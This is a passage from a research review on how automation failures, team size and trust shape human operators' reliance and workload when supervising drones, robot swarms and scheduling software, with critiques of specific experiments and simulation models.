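As failures accumulate, trust does not keep falling at the same rate. Despite its title, *The Impact of Automation Failure on Unmanned Aircraft System Operators’ Performance* (2025) tested 20 students in Beijing on general laboratory tasks. They kept a crosshair on a target with a joystick while software handled warning lights, radio settings and fuel pumps. In each six-minute run with failures, one, two or all three of these automated functions stopped working, for one, two or three one-minute periods.

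Trust was lower after failures than in a run without any, but it soon levelled off as failures increased. Trust was not detectably lower when three functions failed than when two did. A single one-minute failure reduced trust, and a second or third made no detectable difference. The analysis included only 19 people, so it could have missed smaller drops. Still, the pattern suggests that the first failures in a mission may reduce trust the most.

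The questionnaire measured trust in the automation as a whole, so it could not show whether participants still trusted the functions that kept working. Distrust can spread from one part of a system to another. *Exploring System Wide Trust and Dependency Behavior Within an Aviation Environment* (Jackson, 2026) found signs that an unreliable drone lowered trust in a perfectly reliable one.

For *Avoiding automation surprise* (2025), Grindley, Phillips and colleagues interviewed nine working pilots of medium and large drones. Each described one intervention they had initiated and one the system had prompted, for example through a sensor or engine failure. The pilots most often expressed distrust because they did not understand how the automation worked or could not tell what the aircraft was doing, reasons that a count of errors would miss. Asked to imagine being questioned about their trust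 during the incident, one said the answer would have been no, "because I don't know what it's doing".

Pilots most often linked trust to past experience, including having seen the system work again after a failure. One pilot whose aircraft had lost an engine still trusted it, knowing that its safe heights were already programmed and that its parachute and airbag would deploy. A failure may therefore reduce trust less if the operator already knows how the aircraft will respond. However, the pilots were recalling incidents that ended without a crash, and Grindley and colleagues did not measure trust before and after them.

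### Does trust explain reliance?

Unreliable automation lowers both trust and reliance, but that does not prove that people rely on it less because they trust it less. Researchers test that explanation with mediation analysis, estimating how strongly reliability affects trust and how strongly trust predicts reliance at a given level of reliability. If they find both relationships, trust may explain part of reliability's effect on reliance.

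Hussein, Elsawah and Abbass (2020), in *Trust Mediating Reliability–Reliance Relationship in Supervisory Control of Human–Swarm Interactions*, tested whether trust mediates the effect of reliability on reliance. In their experiment, 32 people supervised a swarm of simulated drones that recommended whether to collect each possible target. The researchers varied how reliable the recommendations were and found that trust accounted for a significant part of the effect.

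When the swarm was more reliable, participants accepted more of its good recommendations and more of its bad ones. Accepting more bad recommendations is the better evidence that they relied on the swarm, because even people who ignore an aid agree with it more often when it is more accurate.

Hussein and colleagues note that earlier experiments disagree about whether trust plays this role. Their own analysis can't fully settle the matter, because they changed the swarm's reliability but did not change trust independently of it. A participant who had worked out that the swarm was usually right might have given it a higher rating and accepted more of its advice, without the feeling of trust causing the acceptance.

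The colour experiment by Holland and colleagues suggests the opposite. They measured how often people switched to the aid's answer after first choosing the other one. Switching tended to rise as the aid improved and fall as it got worse, but trust stayed flat, so trust could not have caused the change in switching.

That argument may have a flaw. When a perfect aid disagrees with someone, that person's first answer is always wrong, and people are probably less sure of wrong answers than of right ones. They would then switch more often with a better aid because they were less sure of themselves, even if they had formed no opinion of its reliability. This makes the result weaker evidence against a role for trust than it first appears.

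Other experiments give better reasons to doubt that trust alone determines how operators use automation. Explanations changed how people used the vehicle-selection software without changing their trust in it. Misses and false alarms lowered trust equally but changed behavior in opposite ways. Trust probably affects how much operators rely on automation, but so do the information they can see about each decision and the kind of mistake they have learned to expect.

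### A simulation with the most trust in the worst robot

A computer simulation in Kalluri (2026), *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams*, seems to contradict most of these results. It modelled teams of five people and five robots, with each simulated person following programmed rules for gaining or losing trust after seeing a robot succeed or fail. Average trust was highest, at 73 out of 100, in the scenario where the robots were 40 per cent reliable, and lowest, at 38, where they were 90 per cent reliable. Kalluri interprets the high figure as dangerous overtrust that persists despite repeated failures.

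The scenarios did not start with the same level of trust, however.

| Scenario | Robot reliability | Trust at the start | Average trust at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable robot | 40 per cent | 70 | 73 |
| Baseline | 70 per cent | 50 | 59 |
| Trust recovery | 90 per cent | 20 | 38 |

Trust rose by about 3 points with the worst robots and about 18 with the best. The final ranking mostly reflects the starting values Kalluri chose. The scenarios also differed in other ways, such as how much the robots explained their actions. When only reliability varied, trust was higher in more reliable robots, with a correlation of 0.59.

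That correlation is close to the 0.60 in a 2021 review of human-robot experiments by Hancock and colleagues. But Kalluri had used the same review to set some of the model's rules, so the match is only partly independent evidence. Four of the eight influences on trust that the model covered had effects within the range found in the review.

A simulation like this can run thousands of teams that would be too expensive to test with people, but it cannot show that its assumptions are true. In this model, trust still rose slightly when the robots were 40 per cent reliable. Based on the average changes in trust from the memory test, an aid that unreliable would lose about two points of trust per recommendation, at least at first. To find out which result is closer to the truth for drones, researchers would have to give an aid that is usually wrong to operators who start out trusting it.

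## How the number of vehicles affects trust

Most experiments on reliability change the software and keep the team the same size. Adding vehicles leaves each drone as good as before but gives the operator more of them. Trust might still fall because the operator sees more errors in an hour, distrust of one faulty vehicle may spread to the others, and there is less time to find out why something went wrong. All three reasons depend on the software making mistakes. Reviewers report that in the 2002 experiment, too, trust fell with more aircraft when the aid was imperfect (right 95 per cent of the time).

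### More vehicles, more errors

Suppose each vehicle makes ten independent decisions an hour and gets 95 per cent of them right. With *n* vehicles, the operator can expect 0.05 × 10*n* errors an hour, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95^(10*n*).

| Vehicles | Decisions per hour | Expected errors | Chance of at least one error | Expected correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.5 | 40% | 9.5 |
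| 2 | 20 | 1 | 64% | 19 |
| 4 | 40 | 2 | 87% | 38 |
| 8 | 80 | 4 | 98% | 76 |

If every vehicle makes one mistake in 20 decisions, an operator who counted errors would think eight vehicles eight times as bad as one, but an operator who judged the error rate would have no reason to trust the larger team less. The rate is also easier to judge with a larger team because it makes more decisions. The observed error rate has a standard error of about 7 percentage points after ten decisions and about 2.4 after 80.

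A fall in trust is not always bad. Many operators with a single vehicle would see no errors in their first hour and might trust the software too much, while almost all operators with eight would see at least one. If that explains the fall, the difference between team sizes should shrink with experience, because an operator with one vehicle sees as many decisions in eight hours as an operator with eight vehicles sees in one. In a short experiment, researchers could mistake faster learning for a lasting effect of team size.

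Trust could also fall if errors affect it more than successes do. At 95 per cent reliability, however, there are 19 correct decisions for every error, so an error would have to lower trust more than 19 times as much as a correct decision raises it. In the picture-memory test, the ratio was about three to one.

That comparison assumes that the operator notices the successes. People in the memory test saw every success, but a drone that correctly stays on its path does nothing to draw its operator's attention, while one that strays into a no-fly zone sets off an alarm. With the memory test's figures, trust would fall if the operator noticed fewer than three of every 19 correct decisions. This seems quite possible when one person is watching eight drones, though nobody has measured how much each success or failure changes a drone operator's trust.

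The table also assumes that the vehicles make mistakes independently. Drones running the same software may not, since low sun on a river, for example, could cause errors in every detector at once. If all eight drones always made the same mistakes together, there would still be four errors an hour on average, but 60 per cent of hours would have none and the rest would average about ten. An operator who sees eight drones fail together has good reason to doubt all of them.

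### Distrust that spreads from one vehicle to another

In *The contagion effect of trust in multi-UAV systems*, Mator and Piper distinguish two ways an operator might respond when only one drone fails. With component-specific trust, the operator judges each vehicle on its own record. With system-wide trust, the operator has one general opinion of the system, so one drone's errors lower trust in all of them. Researchers call this spread of distrust "contagion" or the "pull-down effect". Mator and Piper trace it to a 2009 study by Keller and Rice, in which errors by unreliable aids lowered trust in reliable ones.

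If distrust of one faulty vehicle spreads to the rest of the team, team size matters because a larger team is more likely to include a faulty vehicle. If each drone has a 10 per cent chance of developing a fault during a mission, the chance that at least one will is 10 per cent with one drone, 34 per cent with four and 57 per cent with eight.

How far one faulty vehicle lowers trust in the team depends on how operators combine their opinions of the individual vehicles. *Steps Towards Satisficing Distributed Dynamic Team Trust* (2023), a theoretical paper on teams of people and robots, adopts the working hypothesis that the weakest component limits trust in the whole system. If an operator trusts three drones at 6 out of 7 and a faulty one at 3, trust in the team would then be 3, and adding four more drones rated 6 would not raise it. If the operator averaged the ratings instead, trust in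 the team would be 5.25, and adding the four drones would raise it to about 5.6. The paper also notes that a job may need only some of the team. An operator who distrusts one drone can still send another to look at a river bank.

Operators can also be right to distrust other vehicles after one fails, provided those vehicles share the cause of the failure. A faulty image-recognition program on one drone is a reason to doubt every drone that runs it, but a bent propeller is not a reason to doubt the others.

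#### Two aids of unequal reliability

The largest experiment on this question used two decision aids and 329 people. In *Moderators Of Trust And Reliance Across Multiple Decision Aids* (Ross, 2008), students watched two video feeds at once, supposedly from ground robots searching an office building. Each feed had its own aid, which suggested whether a clip showed a terrorist, a civilian, a bomb or an empty room. The students made the final decision on 60 clips per feed in about ten minutes, and nobody told them how reliable the aids were.

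Each aid was right either 75 or 95 per cent of the time. Ross chose one level below and one above the score of people working alone in an earlier test, who got about 82 per cent right. Participants had two good aids, two poor ones or one of each, and a control group had none. Ross also told some participants that the advice came from two fellow students, some that it came from two robots of the same type, and others that it came from two robots of different types.

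Afterwards participants rated their trust in each aid from 1 to 9.

| Supposed source of the advice | 95% aid, partner also 95% | 95% aid, partner 75% | 75% aid, partner also 75% | 75% aid, partner 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 6.65 | 7.21 | 5.40 | 6.30 |
| Two different robots | 7.34 | 6.64 | 5.71 | 6.15 |
| Two robots of the same type | 7.21 | 6.63 | 5.63 | 5.67 |
| All participants | 7.07 | 6.84 | 5.59 | 6.03 |

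Across all participants, a poor partner lowered trust in the good aid by only 0.23 points, which could easily be chance. But that average combines opposite effects, because trust fell when the aids were supposedly robots and rose when they were supposedly people. With robots, a poor partner lowered trust in the good aid by 0.70 points when the two were different types and by 0.58 when they were the same type. With people, trust in the good aid rose by 0.56 points, perhaps because it looked better by comparison.

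Only the result for different robots was statistically significant on its own. Combining the two robot groups gives a drop of about 0.64 points, roughly two and a half standard errors. Leaving out the human group after seeing its result makes that figure less certain, but the robot groups are the relevant ones here because drone operators supervise machines. Ross expected distrust to spread most between robots of the same type, but it did not.

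Participants also trusted a poor aid 0.44 points more when it was paired with a good one, so adding a reliable vehicle might lead an operator to trust an unreliable one too much.

Participants with one good aid and one poor aid distinguished between them, rating the good one about 0.8 points higher. The gap between the group with two good aids and the group with two poor ones was about 1.5 points. The participants with mixed aids were therefore about halfway between purely component-specific trust, which would have kept the whole gap, and purely system-wide trust, which would have removed it.

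The effect on behavior was very small. Participants agreed with the good aid on 85 per cent of clips when its partner was also good and on 83 per cent when its partner was poor, a difference of about one clip in 60. The good aid was equally accurate in both cases, so its accuracy cannot explain the difference.

#### Fighter pilots and four escort aircraft

The journal paper *Is the Pull-Down Effect Overstated?*, by Lyons, Mator, Orr, Alarcon and Barrera, reports that experienced pilots in a cockpit simulator showed no clear sign of distrust spreading from one aircraft to the others. In each of six missions, a fighter pilot monitored four uncrewed aircraft flying alongside and then chose one to strike a ground target. Two missions had no errors. In the other four, as Mator and Piper describe the design, one aircraft lagged behind the formation before correcting itself. Pilots had 20 seconds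 to report the problem before an air battle manager told them about it over the headset.

Each pilot therefore saw 20 healthy aircraft, 12 of them next to a faulty one and eight in trouble-free missions. If distrust had spread, pilots would have rated the 12 lower than the other eight. The 13 pilots did not rate them significantly lower (Dolan, 2024, *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics*).

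The researchers also used two kinds of aircraft, called Snake and Lion, in some missions to try to make distrust less likely to spread. This made no detectable difference. Lyons told Dolan that the scenario may have given pilots too little reason to care which kind they had.

Pilots may be better than students at blaming the right machine, but the pilots' task also made this easy. Only one aircraft failed at a time, the fault was visible and brief, and any pilot who missed it was soon told. Ross's participants had to work out from a stream of uncertain pictures which aid was making more mistakes, and the less reliable aid made about 15 in ten minutes.

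The sample was also small. A simple paired comparison of 13 people has at least an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of about 0.85 standard deviations or more, but the drops for Ross's robots were roughly 0.4 and 0.5. Several ratings from each pilot would improve the chance of detection somewhat. The result does not rule out a moderate effect, and Lyons warned that this was a single small study that others need to repeat.

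Jackson's 2026 drone study, by contrast, did find signs of spreading distrust. Doubt may also spread within a single aid. In an experiment reported in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006), eight students did a tracking task with a joystick while an aid monitored a gauge for failures. The aid caught every failure but raised 32 false alarms in 80 trials. The students could therefore rely on its silence completely, yet they tracked less accurately during silent periods than a group with a perfect aid did, probably because they were still checking the gauge. The experiment did not ask about trust, so this is evidence about attention, but it suggests that operators may start to doubt a function that has never failed them.

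### Swarms as a single thing to trust

In a swarm, many robots coordinate with one another and the operator directs them as a group. The operator may never learn what any one robot has done, and so has little basis for component-specific trust.

In *Trust of Humans in Supervisory Control of Swarm Robots*, Nam, Li and colleagues (2018) studied a swarm that moved as a flock while searching for targets. In the manual condition, the operator chose a heading for the whole flock. In the autonomous condition, a search algorithm chose the heading. In the mixed condition, control switched between the operator and the swarm when performance declined. Operators tended to change the degree of autonomy when they had little trust in the swarm, and they preferred lower levels.

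The calculation for separate vehicles does not apply to such a flock. If an algorithm makes ten decisions an hour about the heading and 95 per cent are right, the operator can expect one error every two hours whether the flock has eight robots or 80. A bad heading sends every robot the wrong way, however, so errors may be more serious in a larger flock.

Participants in Hussein and colleagues' experiment also judged a single system, a group of simulated drones that recommended targets together. Hussein and colleagues varied reliability, and Nam and colleagues compared levels of autonomy, so neither experiment shows whether people trust a large swarm less than a small one.

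Real teams often fall between a swarm and a set of separate vehicles. The four drones in the search for lost walkers have their own search areas and batteries but share one image-recognition program. An operator could reasonably have a different level of trust in each drone's navigation but a single level of trust in the shared program. A single trust rating for "the system" would not show these differences.

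### Less time to learn why an error happened

Suppose it takes three minutes to work out why a drone made a mistake. At the error rates in the table above, an operator with one drone would spend 1.5 minutes per hour on this, and an operator with eight would spend 12 minutes. The operator with eight also has other drones waiting during those minutes, and may note that something went wrong and move on without finding out why.

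An unexplained error could damage trust more than an explained one. An operator who doesn't know that low sun caused a false alert may doubt every drone instead of only those facing the sun. In interviews by Grindley and colleagues, drone pilots most often linked distrust to not understanding what the automation was doing.

There is good evidence that operators have less time for each event as the team grows. In *Managing Multiple Uninhabited Aerial Vehicles* (Nelson, Lefebvre and Andre, 2004), 24 US Air Force Academy cadets supervised three simulated drones for eight minutes and five for another eight. Software proposed new routes, and the cadets had to reject any that entered a threat zone or crossed another drone's path. They also dealt with unidentified aircraft, marked enemy tanks in pictures and responded to a warning light.

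| Measure | Three drones | Five drones |
|---|---|---|
| Time to accept or reject a route | 6.1 seconds | 7.7 seconds |
| Time to respond to an unidentified aircraft | 8.5 seconds | 11.9 seconds |
| Warning-light tasks done correctly | 91% | 71% |
| Enemy tanks identified | 92% | 92% |
| Self-rated situation awareness | 5.67 | 4.46 |

The cadets stayed as accurate on the tanks but did worse on the warning light, and they felt less aware of what was going on. Nelson and colleagues did not ask about trust or vary the quality of the proposed routes. No drone malfunctioned, so the cadets had little to investigate.

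Being busy could also protect trust, because an operator who never notices that a drone took a bad route has no reason to trust it less. With more vehicles to watch, an operator short of time may miss more errors, which would preserve trust, but may also notice more errors that they have no time to investigate, which would lower it. Which effect is stronger would depend on how easy the errors are to notice.

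### The 2023 search-and-rescue experiment

Hartzler and colleagues ran the most direct modern test of team size, comparing four drones with eight. They recruited 31 people and analysed data from 28, of whom 13 had aviation experience and five had worked as drone pilots or sensor operators. Each participant flew four 12-minute missions, two with each team size, in varying order.

In each mission, a tornado had struck Houston and 20 survivors needed help. Participants drew routes on a map for drones to search for them, then used the same drones to deliver water, food or medical supplies from depots. Survivors in critical need died if supplies did not arrive within two minutes. Participants also had to keep the drones out of smoke.

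The software suggested two to four routes at a time. A good suggestion gave a drone carrying supplies a clear path to a survivor who needed them, while a poor one might take it through smoke or outside the search area. The quality switched every three minutes, so each mission had two periods of good advice and two of poor. Participants did not know this beforehand. They could look at a suggestion before deciding, reject the whole set without looking, or accept without looking, in which case the software picked one of the suggested routes at random.

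Participants rated their trust in the suggestions from 1 to 5 during the mission, and a prompt asked for a new rating 30 seconds after each one. Repeated ratings record changes that a questionnaire at the end would miss, but participants often ignored the prompt until a researcher reminded them.

| Measure | Four drones | Eight drones | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survivors found | 91% | 83% | Significant |
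| NASA-TLX workload score | 50.6 | 57.3 | Marginal (*p* = 0.057) |
| Times the participant interacted with each drone | 8.6 | 5.4 | Not tested |
| Deliveries per drone | 3.7 | 2.0 | Not tested |
| Trust and responses to suggestions | – | – | None detected (all *p* > 0.40) |

Eight drones made the job harder but did not detectably change trust. The trust scale was sensitive enough to detect an effect of advice quality, since average trust in the first three minutes of a mission was significantly higher with good advice (2.98) than with poor advice (2.66). Participants also rejected more good suggestions in missions that had begun with poor ones, which suggests that first impressions lasted.

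However, the larger team also had a larger area to search, 3.6 square miles instead of 1.85. Each drone had about the same amount of ground to cover, but the 20 survivors were spread nearly twice as thinly. Hartzler and colleagues think this is the most likely reason participants found fewer of them. The fall in performance may therefore be poor evidence of how the number of drones affects performance.

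The alternating advice is a bigger problem for the findings on trust. Every mission had the same mixture of good and poor periods, so no group supervised four or eight drones with consistently reliable software, and the experiment could not repeat the 2002 comparison between a perfect aid and a slightly imperfect one. The closest comparison was among all four missions, which differed in team size and in whether good or poor advice came first, and trust did not differ there either.

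Participants may have seen no more errors with eight drones than with four. The suggestions were about deliveries, and the total number of deliveries rose only from about 15 per mission to about 16. Hartzler and colleagues report 841 sets of suggestions, between seven and eight per mission, but do not break the figure down by team size. If participants saw about as many poor routes with four drones as with eight, and trust depends on the number of errors people see, we would expect trust to stay the same.

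The experiment wasn't a strong test of time pressure either. Participants interacted with each drone less often when they had eight, but across all missions they still looked at 81 per cent of the suggestion sets before deciding. Hartzler and colleagues took this as a sign that workload was fairly low. People who have time to check advice can usually find its faults themselves.

The workload analysis also seems to have ignored the fact that everyone flew with both team sizes. The reported figures match a test that treats missions as if different people had flown them. Comparing each person's own scores would normally be more sensitive, and might have shown a clear rise in workload instead of a marginal one. If trust was analysed the same way, the test could have missed a modest change. The paper does not report average trust for each team size, so readers cannot tell how close the two averages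 were.

### Which experiments tested number and reliability together

Few experiments have varied both the number of vehicles and the quality of the automation while measuring trust.

| Experiment | Vehicles | Quality of the automation | Effect of number on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruff and colleagues, 2002 | 1, 2 or 4 | 95% or 100% correct | Trust fell with the 95% aid, and rose with the perfect aid under consent |
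| Ruff and colleagues, 2004 (first experiment) | 2 or 4 | 75% correct, or 98–100% | None mentioned in the two main reviews |
| Hartzler and colleagues, 2023 | 4 or 8 | Good and poor advice in every mission | None detected |

Only the 2002 experiment found that the effect of team size on trust depended on reliability. The 2023 result counts against a general rule that more drones mean less trust, but it provides little evidence on whether trust falls with team size when software is slightly unreliable.

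Levinthal and Wickens also studied imperfect automation with several drones, in work from 2005 and 2006. Dixon and colleagues cite the 2005 report for the finding that false alarms disrupted people's other tasks at least as much as misses did. That finding is about performance and does not show whether a larger team lowers trust.

Other experiments with several vehicles kept the number fixed. In *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Operator's Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, Chen, Barnes and Kenny always used four ground robots to test RoboLeader, a software assistant that was right 60 or 90 per cent of the time. Rebensky and colleagues used four drones and varied the level of autonomy.

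Scielzo and Lin (2025) also kept the team at four aircraft in *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*, a follow-up to the 2023 experiment. Their participants, 14 military pilots and 14 novices, directed the uncrewed aircraft from an F-16 simulator. The aircraft combined their sensor readings into a confidence score for each of five possible targets, some of which were decoys. Unlike the 2023 experiment, this one had a mission in which the scores were accurate for all five targets and another in which they were misleading for all five. But Scielzo and Lin raised the workload by having fishing boats turn hostile instead of adding aircraft, so their experiment cannot show how trust changes as the team grows. The boats were also hostile in the mission with accurate scores and neutral in the one with misleading scores, so comparing those two missions would mix the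 effect of accuracy with that of workload.

A better test would separate the number of vehicles from the number of errors. One group could supervise two drones that make 40 decisions each, and another could supervise eight that make ten each, with four errors in both cases. If trust depends only on the number of errors, the two groups should report similar trust. If one drone made all four errors and participants rated every drone separately, the ratings would show whether distrust spreads to the others. Researchers could also pause the simulation after each error for some participants, so that they could see what caused it. This would show how much of any remaining difference comes from lack of time.

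## How low trust adds to the operator's workload

An operator who distrusts the software may check more of its proposals, reject more of them and have to find alternatives. The operator may also sometimes take manual control of a drone. Meanwhile, alerts and proposals from the other drones pile up. Researchers have simulated this chain of events in detail, but most of the supporting data come from experiments that did not deliberately vary trust.

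### Checking, overriding and taking over

Work on single systems gives some support for the link between distrust and checking. *Eye-Tracking Characteristics* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier findings that people with little trust put extra effort into verifying information from automation, and that people who rated their trust lower monitored the automation more often. Chen and colleagues likewise attributed the extra work under management-by-consent in the 2002 experiment to double-checking.

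A small amount of checking can cause long delays when one person serves several vehicles. Suppose four drones each make one proposal a minute, at random moments. Approving a proposal unread takes the operator 2 seconds, and checking it first takes 12 seconds in all. The operator deals with proposals one at a time, in order of arrival. Queueing theory then gives the average time a proposal waits before the operator gets to it:

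wait = *λ* × (average of *S*²) / 2(1 − *ρ*)

Here *λ* is the number of proposals per second, *S* is the time each one takes, and *ρ* is the share of time the operator is busy.

| Share of proposals checked | Time busy | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13% | 0.2 seconds |
| A quarter | 30% | 1.9 seconds |
| Half | 47% | 4.6 seconds |
| Three quarters | 63% | 9.9 seconds |
| All | 80% | 24 seconds |

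Raising the share an operator checks from three quarters to all adds 14 seconds of waiting, which is more than checking the first three quarters adds, because a busy operator has little spare time to catch up.

Manual control takes longer still. If the operator flies drone 3 by hand for a minute, about three proposals arrive from the other drones. Depending on the level of automation, those drones either wait for an answer or act on their proposals before the operator has seen them.

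Distrust can also save time. An operator who no longer trusts the software's suggestions can reject them unread, as participants in Hartzler and colleagues' search-and-rescue experiment were free to do. Catching a bad route early may spare the operator a longer rescue later. Whether distrust adds to workload depends on what the operator does about it and how long each action takes.

### The CHAS model

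Clare's MIT doctoral thesis, *Modeling Real-Time Human-Automation Collaborative Scheduling of Unmanned Vehicles* (2013), turned this chain into a computer simulation, the Collaborative Human-Automation Scheduling (CHAS) model. It represents one person supervising two search drones, an unmanned boat and an armed drone as they look for moving targets. Software assigns tasks to the vehicles. The operator cannot steer a vehicle, but can mark an area on the map for the vehicles to search (a "search task") or ask the software for a new schedule and approve it (a "replan").

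The model has five linked modules.

**Performance.** The map consists of 4,150 cells, and the vehicles search new ones at a rate of

new cells per second = (*a* + *h*) × share of cells still unsearched

where *a* is the software's own search speed and *h* is what the operator adds or takes away. To estimate *a*, Clare ran a 20-minute mission with an "obedient" operator who accepted every schedule and never intervened. The vehicles covered 56.2 per cent of the map, which corresponds to 2.9 cells per second.

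**Perceived performance.** The operator notices changes in the search rate after a delay and compares the rate with an expectation:

gap = (expected rate − perceived rate) / expected rate

The expectation also drifts slowly towards what the operator sees.

**Trust.** The larger the gap, the less capable the software seems. Perceived capability *C* runs from 0 to 100 per cent and drops quickly once performance falls noticeably short of expectations. Trust *T* then moves towards *C*:

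d*T*/d*t* = (*C* − *T*) / *τ*

The time constant *τ* represents the inertia of trust. If *C* stays constant for *τ* seconds, trust moves about 63 per cent of the way to *C*.

**Interventions.** The number of search tasks the operator creates every two minutes, *R*, falls along an S-shaped curve as trust rises:

*R* = *R*min + (*R*max − *R*min) / (1 + e^(*k*(*T* − *T*mid)))

*T*mid is the level of trust at which *R* is halfway between its maximum and minimum, and *k* sets how steep the curve is. Each search task also leads to a fixed number of replans. Clare estimated that operators who created fewer than about 2.5 search tasks every two minutes slowed the search compared with the software working alone. Those who created more sped it up by at most 2 cells per second.

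**Workload.** Clare measured workload as the share of time the operator is busy:

time busy = *L* + *R*(*c* + *nr*) / 120

*L* is the share of time spent on other duties, such as identifying targets and answering messages. Each search task takes *c* seconds to create (2.8 on average) and leads to *n* replans of *r* seconds each. The 120 converts a count per two minutes into a share of time.

Suppose each search task leads to one replan lasting 7 seconds, and falling trust raises *R* from three to five. The share of time the operator is busy then rises by 16 percentage points. If other duties take up 20 per cent of the operator's time, the total rises from 45 to 61 per cent, which still leaves plenty of spare time. If other duties take up 45 per cent, the total rises from about 70 to 86 per cent. In the model, interventions lose value quickly once an operator is busy more than 70 per cent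 of the time, and they are worth nothing at 100 per cent.

The workload formula leaves out much of the checking that distrust might cause. Clare counted only time spent on a task, so an operator who watches the map more anxiously is no busier in the model. The model also keeps the length of a replan constant throughout a mission, so a distrustful operator does not take longer to study each schedule.

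### Feedback loops

The modules form three loops. In the trust loop, a slower search opens a gap between expected and perceived performance, trust falls, and the operator intervenes more, which speeds the search up again. The expectations loop weakens this correction because, as the operator gets used to a slow search, the gap closes, trust recovers and the operator stops intervening.

Distrust can become a self-reinforcing cycle when the operator is overloaded. Once the operator is busy more than 70 per cent of the time, extra interventions help less, so the search slows, trust falls further and the operator intervenes even more. Clare simulated two operators, one busy about half the time and the other busy more than 75 per cent of the time because of other duties. The overloaded operator created more and more search tasks but covered less ground, although the loss was modest. In that simulation,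 the cycle began when the operator was busy about 80 per cent of the time.

### How well the model fitted

Clare compared the model with three data sets. She had built the model from the first, which came from an experiment published in 2012 in which 30 people flew two missions each. The second, published in 2011, came from the same simulator, but with faster vehicles, twice as many targets and a prompt to replan every 30 or 45 seconds. The third came from the robot experiment analysed in *Modeling the Impact of Operator Trust* (Gao, Clare and colleagues, 2013). Operators in that experiment searched a simulated building for victims.

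The table gives *R*², the share of the variation over time that the model reproduced. A perfect match would be 1.

| Data set | Area covered or victims found | Search tasks or manual takeovers | Time busy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 missions used to build the model | 0.98–0.99 | 0.01–0.40 | 0.50–0.70 |
| Harder missions with timed prompts | 0.94–0.96 | 0.78–0.96 | 0.36–0.37 |
| Search-and-rescue robots | 0.99–1.00 | 0.23–0.96 | No data |

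The impressive figures for area covered are weak evidence for the trust part of the model. Area covered can only rise, quickly at first and then more slowly, so many models would fit it. When Clare switched off everything to do with trust and workload, the remaining model still matched the obedient operator's mission with an *R*² of 0.99. Clare also adjusted several of the simulated operator's characteristics, including initial trust, to suit each group of missions. None of the three data sets gave Clare direct ratings of trust.

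The fit for workload was weaker. The model correctly showed that operators prompted every 30 seconds were busier than those prompted every 45 seconds, but it did not reproduce much of the rise and fall in workload within a mission. Clare attributed this to the model's use of a simple straight line over time to represent other duties.

Operators who distrust the software may intervene more without much extra work, provided each intervention is quick. Using the first data set, Clare compared the 11 missions that covered the most ground with the 26 that covered the least. Operators in the best missions created 4.4 search tasks every two minutes, compared with 2.4 in the worst (a higher *R* in the workload formula). They were also less satisfied with the software's plans, and Clare used satisfaction as a stand-in for trust. Yet they were not significantly busier, partly because they spent less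 time on each new schedule (a lower *r*).

### Taking over robots by hand

Gao and colleagues collected data on manual takeovers, which Clare's simulator did not allow. Pairs of operators watched camera feeds from 24 simulated robots and marked victims on a map. The robots found their own way around, but an operator could drive one by hand. Each pair did three 25-minute trials in the same building, with 34 victims in new places each time.

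Operators spent more time driving robots by hand in later trials. In interviews, many complained that the planning software sent robots back to places they had already searched and left others unexplored, and that it could not be trusted. Gao and colleagues concluded that operators took over because they were losing trust. However, operators did not rate their trust during the trials, and by the third trial they knew the building and had more practice at driving. Either could have led them to take over more often.

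Operators who rarely took over and drove by hand found the fewest victims. Those who took over most found no more than the middle group, but reported more time pressure. The abstract describes this as higher workload, but overall workload scores did not differ significantly between the groups, and time pressure was the only part of the NASA-TLX that did. This is still some evidence that taking over often makes operators feel more rushed, although feeling rushed may also lead them to take over more.

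Gao and colleagues used these results to build a simpler model related to CHAS. In their model, lower trust leads to more takeovers, which help until the operator is overloaded. They reproduced the three groups by changing only the initial level and the time constant of trust.

| Use of manual control | Initial trust | Time constant |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 95% | 90 minutes |
| Medium | 60% | 60 minutes |
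| High | 15% | 30 minutes |

With a time constant of 90 minutes, trust moves only about a quarter of the way to perceived capability during a 25-minute trial. With a time constant of 30 minutes, it moves more than half of the way. The simulated number of victims found was within 2.3 per cent of the real number for every group. But Gao and colleagues had chosen these values to fit the data, after assuming that people who rarely took over were the most trusting. The model shows that differences in trust could produce the pattern, but other differences between operators might too.

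### Changing trust on purpose

To test whether distrust causes extra work, researchers have to change trust while keeping the software the same. *Influencing Trust for Human-Automation Collaborative Scheduling of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles* (Clare, Cummings and Repenning, 2015) reports an experiment that did this by "priming", which here meant giving people information to shape their expectations before they started. Clare's thesis describes the experiment in full.

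Forty-eight students and researchers at MIT each flew two 20-minute missions in the same simulator. After training, 16 of them read six favourable comments by earlier users, who called the scheduler fast, intuitive and smart. Another 16 read six unfavourable ones, for example that it made poor decisions. The remaining 16 read no comments. During the missions, a small window prompted participants every two minutes to rate their trust from 1 to 7. The experiment also tested two changes to an on-screen performance chart, but neither affected the area covered.

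Favourable comments raised trust. Before the missions, people who had read them rated their trust 14 per cent higher than those who had read nothing and 21 per cent higher than those who had read unfavourable comments. During the missions, the differences were 15 and 24 per cent. Unfavourable comments did not significantly lower trust compared with no comments. The groups did not differ significantly in a questionnaire at the end, so the effect seems to have worn off as people gained experience of the scheduler.

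The evidence on workload was mixed. The groups were busy for about the same share of the time. Clare also timed people's responses to five requests in the chat window, on the theory that someone with spare attention answers sooner. The group with unfavourable comments took 61 per cent longer than the group with favourable ones on one question and 46 per cent longer on another. The other three showed no significant difference.

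Those two delays are the most direct evidence here that lower trust adds to workload, because the experimenters had changed trust deliberately. But a slow reply might only mean that the person was looking at the map. In the same experiment, people frustrated by a demanding performance chart answered late messages faster, and Clare similarly suggested that they might have turned their attention to the chat window.

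Unfavourable comments may also have led to serious mistakes. In 14 of the 96 missions, the operator destroyed a friendly target or fired when the rules forbade it. People who had read unfavourable comments flew 11 of those missions, where about five would be expected by chance. Clare thought they might have had less attention to spare for instructions, or might have been frustrated with the system.

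For the participants as a whole, the comments had no detectable effect on the area covered (*p* = 0.98), contrary to the CHAS model's prediction of 68.6 per cent coverage after unfavourable comments, 62.7 per cent with no comments and 60.3 per cent after favourable ones.

### Gamers and the right amount of trust

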